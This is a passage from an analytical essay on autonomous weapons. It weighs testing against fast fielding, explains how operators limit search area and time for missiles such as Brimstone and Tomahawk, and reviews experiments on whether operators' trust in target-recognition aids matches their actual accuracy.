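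Delaying a weapon for more testing can also get people killed. Soldiers whose base comes under drone attack every week may be safer with an interceptor that has had little testing than with no interceptor. Hegseth applied this argument to counter-drone weapons in a memorandum of 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a weapon. Approvers are to grant temporary permission when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed, and lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy in November,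 so some details may have changed.

Much of this is sensible for the weapons it covers. If an interceptor wrongly attacks a large bird over an empty perimeter, the unit loses an interceptor. That unit gets the protection and bears most of the risk. When a munition searches for vehicles in a populated district, the side that launches it benefits from early fielding, but civilians bear much of the risk from false alarms. The argument for speed is weaker for such munitions, and it would be a mistake to extend the counter-drone rules to them just because the software is similar.

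Supporters of faster fielding can also point out that the results of long tests may be out of date by the time the tests end. An enemy can change its camouflage in a week, and engineers may have retrained the recogniser several times since the first trial. According to the passage of the revised targeting doctrine that NDTV quotes, the military may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare and its adversaries' progress. If war does move that fast, a country that tests for three years might have outdated software when it faces its enemy's newest decoys.

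Some tests are quick, however. Once testers have built a large set of recorded cases, including every past mistake, they can run each new version of the recogniser on it overnight. If a unit reports a new kind of camouflage, testers can add its pictures within days. Engineers would still need captive flights and live shots after larger changes, but a small correction needn't restart the whole programme. Services can also save time by sharing results, as Hegseth intends in his memorandum. But the second service needs to check that it will use the weapon in similar conditions, because an interceptor that did well in the desert may behave differently beside a civilian airport.

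The more serious objection to temporary approvals is that an official who approves a weapon because its risk looks low needs enough trials to tell a low risk from a high one. A weapon that picks the wrong target one time in five has a 51% chance of getting through three trials without an error, about an 11% chance of getting through 10, and about a 1% chance of getting through 20. The first couple of dozen trials catch most of the very bad weapons, so they are the worst ones to skip. Going from 59 trials to 299 takes far longer and mostly separates fairly good weapons from very good ones. A military in a hurry could reasonably put off those later trials, at least for weapons it keeps away from civilians.

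If testing leaves questions about a weapon open, the military has to answer them after fielding it, which requires somebody to keep monitoring it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continue to monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the Pentagon's own guidelines encourage such monitoring. The office that helps staff follow those guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought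 it unlikely to fill the others.

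## What does an operator check before release?

An officer about to release a weapon can find out more about the area it will search and change where and for how long it searches, but can't retest or retrain its recogniser. Armed forces publish few weapon manuals, but the public briefings, doctrine papers and histories deal mostly with four questions: what else is in the search area, how long ago the target was last seen, whether the weapon can recognise that type of target, and whether anyone can call it back.

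### What a Brimstone crew sets

One of the clearest public lists of settings is for Brimstone, the British missile that uses radar to search for armoured vehicles. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by the weapons leader of a Royal Air Force (RAF) squadron, lists five settings that each attack needs: the target's position, the distance at which the seeker starts to search, the distance at which it stops, the distance at which the missile destroys itself, and the attack mode.

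The missile flies the first part of its route without searching, so it can pass over a village or a friendly column without examining the vehicles there. It begins to search shortly before the target's expected position. If it has found nothing by the stop-search distance, it stops searching and later destroys itself. None of the five settings determines how closely an object must match a stored target before the missile attacks.

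The attack mode determines how several missiles divide the targets. In a point attack, they all search the same area. In a column attack, three or six missiles each take a different vehicle according to its place in the line. In an area attack, up to 12 missiles search neighbouring patches of ground. A crew that chooses a column attack therefore needs to know that the whole column is hostile, or at least that the radar can distinguish anything else in it from the targets.

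In 2006 Brimstone worked against tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence vehicles. Mulholland listed a data link and software for towns, buildings and targets at sea as future work. A crew could send the missile after tanks in open country with some confidence, but had no good reason to send it into a street. Nobody could recall it after launch because it had no data link.

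The RAF had fired 22 Brimstones in its evaluation trials, and 21 had hit. This rules out only miss rates above about 20%, by the method used earlier for trials with no misses, adjusted for the one miss here. The briefing doesn't mention what other vehicles were on the range, so the trials provide little evidence about false alarms.

*JDN 2/11* (2011), a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft that is no longer in force, similarly judged that some autonomous attack was probably achievable where targets were easy to distinguish and there were few other objects that might confuse the sensor. It expected experience with the Brimstone missile to help in those conditions, but to help little in towns or coastal waters. It gave a tank on open ground as an example of an object that was simple to recognise, and a particular vehicle in a queue of traffic as a difficult one.

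These checks matter to the person who makes them because, according to the note, legal responsibility stays with the last person to authorise the action, on the assumption that the system will then behave predictably. But the note predicts that systems will become less predictable as the mission and its surroundings become more complex. Someone who sends a weapon on a long search over a busy district is therefore responsible for a result they are poorly placed to foresee. According to the note, somebody would supervise long missions of this kind throughout, over a two-way link that might not need to be continuous.

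### Old sightings and wide circles

As in the earlier Tomahawk example, a ship can move a long way while a missile flies towards it. This matters more to the officer who fires when more ships are near the target. The figures below are illustrative, with a range and speed close to the anti-ship Tomahawk's. All miles are nautical.

Suppose a missile flies 250 miles at 470 knots towards a ship that can make 25 knots. The flight takes 32 minutes. The ship can travel 13.3 miles in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square miles. If neutral ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 200 square miles, the circle will contain about 2.8 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is e^−2.8, or about 6%.

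If the attacker first closes to half the distance, the flight takes 16 minutes. The radius of the circle halves, so its area falls to a quarter. It now holds about 0.7 neutral ships on average, and the chance that it holds none rises to about 50%.

Getting the same result by improving the seeker would be harder. If the seeker correctly rejected half of all neutral ships, the full-range circle would still contain, on average, 1.4 that it would accept, and the chance of there being none would be only 25%. To match halving the flight time, the seeker would have to reject three out of four neutral ships.

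These figures are for a target ship sighted at the moment of launch. If the sighting is older, the ship has had longer to move.

| Age of sighting at launch | Flight time | Area where the ship may be | Neutral ships expected there | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 140 square miles | 0.7 | 50% |
| None | 32 minutes | 560 square miles | 2.8 | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 2,090 square miles | 10 | 1 in 35,000 |
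| 60 minutes | 32 minutes | 4,610 square miles | 23 | Less than 1 in a billion |

If the sighting is an hour old, launching from half the distance hardly helps, because the circle where the target could be would still contain about 16 neutral ships. Sighting the target again just before launch would help far more.

Knowing the target's course also helps. If the crew can assume the ship will stay within 30 degrees either side of its last known heading, the ship must be in a sixth of the circle. With a fresh sighting at full range, the chance that this slice holds no neutral ship is about 63%. The assumption fails if the ship's captain realises the ship has been spotted and turns away.

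A neutral ship in the circle won't necessarily be hit, since the missile may find its intended target first. If the missile meets the ships in random order and attacks the first one, it hits the intended target about 34% of the time from full range and 72% from half range. Real merchant ships follow shipping lanes rather than scattering at random, so a planner who knows the lanes can often route the missile around them, but without that knowledge may send it straight along one.

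Even with a fresh sighting, an officer who wanted a 95% chance of an empty circle would have to fire from about 34 miles, which leaves little point in having a missile that can fly 250 miles.

### Why the Navy gave up its first anti-ship Tomahawk

GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, put the cost of each anti-ship Tomahawk at about $4.4 million, five times the $886,000 cost of a Harpoon. The Harpoon could reach about 60 miles, while the Tomahawk flew about four times as far, beyond the range of any sensor on the firing ship.

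The Navy tried to solve the problem mainly by giving better information to the people who fired the missile. *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, describes how new computers combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders into a picture of all the traffic at sea. Between reports, the computers moved each ship's plotted position along its estimated course. The crew then planned a route on which the missile was likely to detect its target and unlikely to detect merchant ships. In the early 1970s, such information was typically several hours old when it reached a firing ship. The finished system usually cut this to less than an hour, which was still a long time by the arithmetic above.

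The Navy wanted 90% of missiles to hit their original target. Naval Gazing reports a simulation from the 1980s in which ships fired 139 missiles and only 17, or 12%, hit the intended ship. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, and eight hit neutral ships. The post doesn't explain what happened to the other 61 or name the study the numbers come from. Half of the missiles did hit an enemy ship, which the post presents as a respectable result.

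The missile entered service on ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. In 1994 the Navy took the last of them off its warships, according to CSIS's *Tomahawk*, and it later converted them to other versions. Writers disagree about the reason. The U.S. Naval Institute (2016) blames the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away, and adds that a fast ship could move far during the missile's flight. Naval Gazing mentions widespread dissatisfaction with its accuracy but links the removal to the end of the Cold War.

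The Navy knew from the start that it might not hit the right ship, so that doubt can't explain why it withdrew the missile when it did. GAO wrote in 1981 that tests and exercises in 1978 had shown serious limits in the Navy's ability to find and identify distant ships, and called identification "especially weak". The Navy deployed the missile anyway and kept it for more than a decade. By the early 1990s the Soviet fleet was no longer a serious threat, and the land-attack Tomahawk had just proved itself in the Gulf War. The Navy was unlikely to fire its anti-ship missiles, but very likely to use them if they were converted for land attack.

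But the end of the Cold War also made the doubt more serious. Against a Soviet battle group in mid-ocean, a missile that missed its target cruiser and hit a destroyer beside it was still useful. The 53 hits on other enemy ships would have looked much worse in the Persian Gulf, where most of the other ships nearby would have been tankers and ferries. Commanders had good reason to trust the same seeker less once they were likely to use it in such waters.

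Cost was also a factor. GAO had pointed out in 1981 that nobody had officially approved the need for the missile and that the threat was "relatively low". In 1994 work began on a Tomahawk for both ships and land targets, with an imaging seeker and possibly a link for changing targets in flight. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1996 because it was too expensive, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. The Navy still seems to have wanted a long-range anti-ship missile that could better discriminate between targets, but not at that price when there was no large enemy fleet. Most plausibly, the Soviet collapse determined when the old missile was withdrawn, and few people defended it because of doubts about its target selection.

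The surveillance network stayed in use longer than the missile. During the Gulf War, coalition navies used it to find suspicious ships and send boarding parties to them. Old or mistaken information was much less dangerous for this purpose, because the worst likely result was an unnecessary inspection.

### Why Brimstone gained a laser

Brimstone's designers meant it for a war against massed Soviet armour, in which almost every armoured vehicle beyond the front line would be hostile. By the time it entered service in March 2005, the RAF was flying over Iraq, where targets were more likely to be pickup trucks among civilian traffic. According to CSIS, the RAF issued an urgent requirement in 2007 for a version that could also home in on a laser.

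With laser guidance, a person points a laser at the target and the missile steers towards the reflected light. The weapon is semi-autonomous because the person chooses the individual vehicle. If a child walks into view, the crew can usually move the laser spot onto empty ground, as long as the missile still has time to turn.

There is good evidence that rules of engagement forced this change, although the rules aren't public. FlightGlobal (2011), an aviation news site, describes the original radar seeker as "incompatible with the rules of engagement" for the conflicts of the time. According to Defense Media Network, the rules required a person to watch the engagement until impact. Official statements were vaguer. When the head of the RAF confirmed the upgrade in June 2008, the Ministry of Defence said it was meant to make existing weapons "more suitable for the environment they're operating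 in" (FlightGlobal, 2008).

FlightGlobal dates the laser version's first combat use to Afghanistan in 2008, while RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* gives 2009. The later date fits better for Afghanistan, because the Tornado jets that carried the missile weren't due to arrive there until early 2009.

According to Defense Media Network, the problem with the old mode was that a school bus and a pickup full of insurgents look much the same on the missile's radar. Even perfect recognition of vehicle types wouldn't have solved this, because farmers and insurgents in Afghanistan drove the same pickups. Only someone who had watched the driver, or had other intelligence about the vehicle, could tell which pickups were lawful targets.

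So the rules don't show that the RAF thought the radar seeker was bad at its original job. In his briefing, Mulholland called the missile "mature, capable and rigorously tested". The autonomous mode also survived the upgrade. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), a data sheet from the manufacturer, lists three modes, and MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023) lists the same three:

- laser guidance alone, for stationary targets that reflect little radar
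- laser and radar together, for fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings
- fire-and-forget, in which the missile finds its own targets.

Over Syria and Iraq, crews again did not use the autonomous mode. UST Media reports that the rules there required them to identify the target by eye and have the missile locked on to it before launch. MBDA told FlightGlobal that more than 98% of missions with the new version in Afghanistan and Libya had succeeded. That figure comes from the manufacturer, and because people selected the targets, it is not evidence of how well the missile would have selected them itself.

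In Afghanistan, Britain allowed guns that defended bases against incoming rockets and mortar shells to fire automatically. The ministry's doctrine note accepts this because a person couldn't respond in time and because the damage from not firing justified the expected harm to others. Neither reason applied to a missile searching for pickups, since the crew usually had time to look first and the search area was full of civilian vehicles.

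The original requirement was for a missile that worked in all weathers, demanded little of the crew and could destroy several vehicles in one pass. The RAF gave up some of this by using laser guidance, which needs a clear line of sight, so cloud or smoke can prevent an attack, and somebody has to keep the laser on each target. These were modest drawbacks against opponents with few air defences. Against an armoured division with modern missiles, aircraft that had to stay and watch every impact might not survive, and the autonomous mode would look much more attractive.

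### How limits stand in for trust

In all these cases, people who doubted a recogniser, or knew little about it, tried to give it fewer chances to be wrong.

Suppose the manual gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the true rate in that day's conditions is 20%. The table shows how much this mistake matters to a crew. It again assumes that the weapon's errors are unrelated to one another.

| Non-targets the weapon examines | Chance it accepts at least one, if the rate is 5% | The same, if the rate is 20% |
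|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the area holds no non-targets, the crew doesn't need to know the false-alarm rate. If it holds two, it still matters if the true rate is four times the manual's figure, but the risk is lower than it would be with 20 non-targets and a correct manual.

A time limit works in a similar way. If 30 civilian vehicles an hour pass a crossroads, a munition watching it will examine about 20 of them in 40 minutes and about two in four minutes. A shorter search also gives the real target less time to appear, so the crew needs better information about when it will come.

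Restricting a weapon to certain types of target can reduce the risk to civilians. If it may attack only tanks, civilians are unlikely to own one, and relatively few of their vehicles look like one. The restriction helps much less with a type such as "truck", because civilians also use trucks, so the weapon can identify a truck correctly and still kill the wrong people.

An operator who can abort an attack provides a second check on the target, after the software's. If the operator watches the weapon's video and stops four out of five wrong attacks, the effect is the same as cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%. The operator needs a working link, a clear picture and enough time to question what the software has marked as a target. In fast air defence, crews may have only seconds.

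The officer still has to trust whoever reported that the road was closed to civilians or that no merchant ship was within 20 miles. Trusting that report is often safer than trusting the weapon's recogniser, because a commander can send a drone to check a road but can't easily check a neural network. But if the report is wrong, the weapon will be examining civilian vehicles with a recogniser that the officer had decided not to rely on.

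### Crowds and jamming

Area limits work badly in towns. Suppose a town has 1,000 vehicles per square kilometre. Even a box 100 metres on each side would hold ten, and a weapon with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 40% chance of mistaking at least one for a target. The crew can't make the box much smaller, because a target moving at 30 kilometres an hour crosses it in 12 seconds. An enemy who learns that certain weapons aren't used in towns also has a reason to park vehicles there.

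A limit on area also works only if the weapon calculates its own position correctly. CSIS reports that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about ten Tomahawks drifted off course and crashed in Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran, and attributes the navigation trouble to featureless desert that gave the missiles too little to steer by. Those missiles were flying to fixed coordinates, but a weapon that searches for its own target could drift in the same way and search the wrong district while its software calculates that it is still inside the permitted area. An enemy can cause a similar error by jamming or faking satellite navigation signals.

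Jamming most directly affects the operator's ability to abort. Scharre and Horowitz list among the main advantages of autonomy that a weapon can keep working when communications are poor or blocked. Militaries therefore most want autonomous weapons in places where an abort command is least likely to get through. The same tension appears in the British doctrine note, which calls for a two-way link on long, complicated missions but also describes autonomy as a useful back-up for when links fail.

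Designers have to decide beforehand what a weapon does when it loses its link to the operator. If it breaks off, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, the operator can no longer abort the attack, possibly over an area that seemed acceptable only because somebody would be watching. A compromise is to let it continue only against a target that a person approved before the link failed, which rules out any target that appears later. The time limit on searching is less vulnerable to jamming because it needs only a working clock.

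## Does operators' confidence follow the weapon's real accuracy?

Experiments suggest that people's trust in a machine only loosely follows its accuracy. The match is closer when someone tells them how accurate the machine is than when they have to work it out from a handful of results. This matters because an officer who doubts a weapon's ability to recognise targets can give it a smaller area and less time to search, but one who trusts it too much will see no need to.

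To measure properly whether operators' confidence follows accuracy, researchers have to control the machine's accuracy and record both what people say about the machine and what they do with it. Few studies do all three. Nearly all the experiments also test advice that a person can reject, not the release of a weapon that then selects its own target.

### What soldiers say they trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He describes the results in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Each officer read nine scenarios about a future war in which US forces used a new AI-enabled technology. Lushenko varied nine of its features at random, including whether it was lethal, how autonomous it was and how often it misidentified targets. The officers rated their trust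 in it from 1 to 5.

Officers trusted the technology more if it was precise, supervised by a human and non-lethal. Their trust fell sharply when it carried out strikes autonomously. Stated trust therefore seems to follow accuracy, at least when a researcher supplies the accuracy figure. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

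That officer's condition is hard to apply. If precision means the share of attacks that hit a real target, it depends on the base rate of real targets as well as on the weapon, so the same weapon could meet the condition in one place and fall far short of it in another.

Lushenko then gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets on university officer-training courses. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept a technology that misidentified targets, particularly if it contributed most to the mission. This may not be overtrust, because the scenario told the cadets the error rate, and they may have estimated the danger correctly and judged it worth accepting. A survey about a hypothetical weapon can reveal such preferences, but not whether people would recognise a poor weapon without being told.

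Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, came closer to real weapons by collecting data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live firing. Most of the events involved armed drones or armed four-legged robots. The Army researchers wrote their own questionnaire because the standard ones had mostly been tried on civilians or on young recruits with little operational experience. Some questions asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire or avoiding friendly casualties.

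The researchers sorted the questions by which ones people answered alike and found four groups. The first three concerned whether the machine followed the plan, how dangerous it was, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained favourable statements about trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction from what was expected. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing. An army that used the questionnaire to decide whether soldiers trusted a drone might instead be measuring whether they found the drone useful or frightening.

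People can also say they distrust a technology yet act as if they trust it. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* points out that operators give many reasons for not trusting AI, but people who are wary of new software often give it their personal data anyway. Some also do things in automated vehicles that the manufacturers warn against.

### Telling a good aid from a poor one

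*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) tested whether trained operators' trust would reflect a large difference in a target identifier's accuracy. In a flight simulator, 22 US Army drone operators spent an hour searching a busy civilian area for an important person. During the search, the identifier alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles, and they had to check each alert with the drone's camera and report whether a vehicle was there. The identifier had 90% accuracy and 10% false alerts for 11 of the operators, and 70% accuracy and 30% false alerts for the other 11.

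Afterwards, two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, but answers to two individual questions did differ. Operators with the better identifier rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when uncertain. But when there are many questions, answers to a few will usually differ by chance, and the researchers used a type of test that makes it easier to find a difference in the expected direction.

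The study was too small to show that the operators didn't notice the difference in accuracy. The researchers had planned for 34 people, but the pandemic cut recruitment. They had expected the two groups' average trust to differ by about one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, but found a difference of less than 0.2. A study would need roughly 400 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 reliably. The result shows little except that a 20-point gap in accuracy doesn't always produce an obvious gap in trust.

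The most tired operators also showed the largest gap in trust between the good and the poor identifier. The gap was 5.0 points on the researchers' measure, compared with 1.4 in the middle group and 0.4 among the least tired. The most tired operators had all come in the evening, after a duty day that began at about half past five in the morning. Some earlier work found a similar pattern. Tired people may resent the effort of checking a machine that keeps getting things wrong. But the 22 people were divided into six groups, with fewer than four per group on average, which is too few to establish the pattern.

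Chance makes it hard to learn accuracy from experience, even for an operator who pays close attention. Suppose an operator checks ten alerts from a targeting aid and eight are correct. The probability of that result is 19% if each alert has a 90% chance of being correct, and 23% if each has a 70% chance. The operator therefore has almost no basis for telling whether the aid is 90% or 70% accurate. The user of an autonomous munition may get fewer than ten checked results in a year.

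People also learn less from an AI's results than they could. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed across three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each answer, people changed their estimate of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory requires.

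For example, someone might start with the confidence they would have after seeing nine correct results out of ten. They then see ten more, of which only five are correct. That makes 14 out of 20, so their estimate of the weapon's accuracy should fall from 90% to 70%. A person who adjusts half as far would estimate 80%.

Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next, even though its accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. Someone who finished one task with an estimate ten points higher began the next with an estimate three or four points higher. Their decisions to rely on the AI depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was, so a belief carried over from an earlier task would affect what they did. These were everyday tasks with no danger, so the exact figures won't apply to soldiers. But a crew that has watched a munition do well in the desert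 could easily make the same mistake after moving to a town.

According to earlier research that Wilson and colleagues review, operators lose trust in an aid when it fails at something they find easy, and gain trust when it finds a target they think is hard to spot. These reactions could mislead people about neural networks. A network that misses one tank in plain view may be better overall than its crew now believes, and one that finds a tank under a net may still mistake tractors for targets. Operators can also keep distrusting a system that has a good record. Wilson and colleagues mention Army operators who land the Shadow drone by hand, working through a complicated checklist, even though its automatic landing is highly reliable.

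### When people know the reliability

Armies have tried to prevent friendly fire with a device on a soldier's rifle that sends a laser query to a transponder on the other person's helmet. A reply means the person is a friend. No reply gives a result of "unknown", and the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The soldier has to decide how much weight to give that result.

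Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) ran experiments on simulated combat to test whether people would rely on the aid more appropriately if told how reliable it was. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the final report on the Canadian defence project behind the experiments, summarises the work.

A soldier may shoot well or badly for reasons that have nothing to do with the aid, so counting correct decisions isn't enough to show whether soldiers' confidence follows the aid's accuracy. The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how ready they are to fire (response bias). The theory also gives the best response bias for a given situation, which researchers can compare with people's actual bias.

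To take an invented example, suppose that 80% of people who give an "unknown" result are enemies, and that shooting a friend is three times as bad as letting an enemy go. A soldier looks at the person's clothing and movements. Call L the number of times more likely that appearance would be if the person were an enemy than if they were a friend. The soldier should fire if

L > 3 × (1 − r) / r

where r is the share of "unknown" results that come from enemies. With r at 80% the cut-off is 0.75, so the soldier should fire even if the person looks slightly more like a friend. If r is only 60%, the cut-off rises to 2, and the soldier should fire only if the appearance clearly suggests an enemy.

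Researchers can estimate the cut-off a soldier actually uses from the shares of enemies and friends he shoots, assuming that their appearances follow two equally wide bell curves. Among the "unknown" results, a soldier who shoots 80% of enemies and 20% of friends has a cut-off of 1, while one who shoots 93% of enemies and 42% of friends has a cut-off of about 0.34. Both tell enemies from friends equally well. With the 80% aid, however, the first relies on the aid slightly too little and the second relies on it far too much.

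In the experiments, people who had to estimate the aid's reliability found it difficult. Those who knew the true figure trusted the aid and relied on it more appropriately. This is encouraging for anyone who writes a weapon manual, since it suggests that giving operators an accurate reliability figure can help them judge how far to trust the weapon when repeated experience often doesn't.

People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it. But belief and reliance were not highly correlated, so two people who thought the aid was equally accurate might use it quite differently. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

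Another experiment varied how soldiers activated the aid and the form of its result. These changes affected how much people trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. After a manufacturer redesigns a screen, crews might therefore report more trust in the weapon on a questionnaire but use it as they did before.

A further experiment compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. People distinguished friends from enemies better when a symbol visibly degraded as reliability fell. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with the identification instead of showing them separately.

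In these experiments, the reliability figure was accurate for the conditions in which people used it. A weapon crew may instead receive a figure from desert trials in which half the objects were tanks. If people respond well to an accurate figure, they'll probably respond just as readily to an outdated one. In 2021, the Air Force's recogniser reported a figure of 90% for itself but was right only about a quarter of the time. Passing that figure on to operators would have misled them.

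### What explanations do to trust

A manual can also explain why a weapon makes mistakes. For example, the seeker might confuse lorries with missile launchers at dusk because both have long, warm bodies. An early set of experiments gives some reason to doubt that such explanations help a crew judge the weapon better.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for soldiers with the help of an automated detection aid. Students with little experience of the aid tended to trust it. Once they had seen it make errors, they distrusted it, even if it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err made students trust it and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

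Explaining the errors apparently made them seem understandable, and people forgave them for that reason. But people can know why an aid errs without knowing how often it does. A crew told that the weapon makes mistakes with lorries at dusk can avoid using it then, but may also feel that it now understands the weapon's faults and stop worrying about the ones nobody has found.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened to cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to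 consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. Schneier calls the research interesting but doesn't assess it.

Less aversion to the recommendations means better calibration only if the recommendations were good enough to accept. If they were poor, the explanations made matters worse, as they did for some of the Cameron students. More thoughtful evaluation is a better sign, since someone who weighs a recommendation carefully has at least a chance of rejecting a bad one.

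An officer who learns why a system recommends a particular building can compare the reasons with other intelligence, but the Cameron students learned only why the aid erred in general, so they had nothing to check in a particular case. A weapon crew is in the same position before release, because the weapon hasn't yet found a target and can't explain its choice. A manual could reduce the danger by giving the measured error rate beside each explanation, though nobody seems to have tested this with weapon crews.

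### Do people follow machines too readily or too little?

Unlike the Israeli results, other experiments have found a tendency to approve whatever a computer suggests. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), people decided under uncertainty whether targets were enemies or civilians and whether to kill them. A robot then gave random advice. When this advice contradicted their decisions, people reversed them in most cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

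*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both tendencies in the same people. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, and some pictures hid part of the aircraft. They then usually received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

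The researchers counted following wrong advice as automation bias, and not following correct advice as algorithm aversion. They used only the easier pictures, in which people could check the answer themselves.

| Easier pictures with AI advice | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

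The statistical model that allowed for differences between the groups predicted that the cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Yet the two groups reported almost the same general trust in AI, averaging 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, so asking only about trust would not have revealed the difference in behavior.

The figures for algorithm aversion are probably much too high. The trial numbers are close to what one would expect if the researchers counted every easier picture with AI advice, even when the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who was already right had no reason to change their answer, but would be counted as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that people reject good advice far more often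 than they accept bad advice therefore needs better evidence.

The researchers also chose at random whether the advice was correct, so it was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance when the choice is between friendly and hostile. A perfectly calibrated person would have ignored it, and the researchers' method would have classed that person as highly averse. If half the trials had correct advice, the advice made the public less accurate, changing about 143 of their answers from right to wrong and 78 from wrong to right. It made the cadets slightly more accurate, changing about 29 answers from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong.

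The Israeli and American results don't necessarily conflict. Kahn and colleagues compared people's decisions with the correct answer. The Israeli researchers seem to have compared people's responses to AI with their responses to ordinary intelligence, judging by the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which apparently describes the same project. An officer could approve fewer strikes on an AI's recommendation than on a human analyst's and still approve too many.

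The stakes probably also explain part of the difference. Rejecting a recommended strike spares any bystanders, so caution about civilians and distrust of the machine lead to the same choice. That fits the finding that aversion was strongest where collateral damage would be high. In the aircraft task, neither answer was the cautious one, since wrongly calling an aircraft friendly lets an attacker through. But high stakes can't be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's participants were deciding whether to kill and still deferred to a robot that gave random advice.

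Laboratory stakes are imaginary, which can distort the results because participants who lose nothing by following a bad alarm have little reason to learn which alarms are bad. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that participants paid attention to how often an alarm went off and ignored how the automation behaved. They attribute this to a simple reward system with no explicit penalty for trusting the automation.

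People also seem to rely on a machine when they can't check its answer, and time pressure and poor visibility both make checking harder. Holbrook's participants had to judge uncertain targets, while the 3.9% and 9.0% in the table come from pictures that showed enough to identify the aircraft. This explanation is plausible, but Kahn and colleagues changed the time limit and visibility together, so their experiment doesn't show how much either one matters. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing darkened goggles, with an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. Visibility had a statistically significant effect, but 12 soldiers are too few to settle the question.

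Expertise helps, but a little knowledge can make judgement worse. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the younger, university-educated people who later served as the comparison group for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues describe the result, published in 2024, as a Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little overestimate what they know. Automation bias was a particular problem among people who knew a little about AI, and was weaker among those who knew more. A short familiarisation course could therefore make a crew's confidence a poorer match for the weapon's accuracy.

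The cadets had more experience with AI than the public, but they were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. Someone who can recognise a tail shape needs less advice. The researchers still found a difference between the groups after allowing for practice scores, so skill at the task may not be the main reason. Cadets also differ from other young people in ways that no model includes, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI progressed rapidly. The result is consistent with the idea that military training improves calibration, but doesn't prove it.

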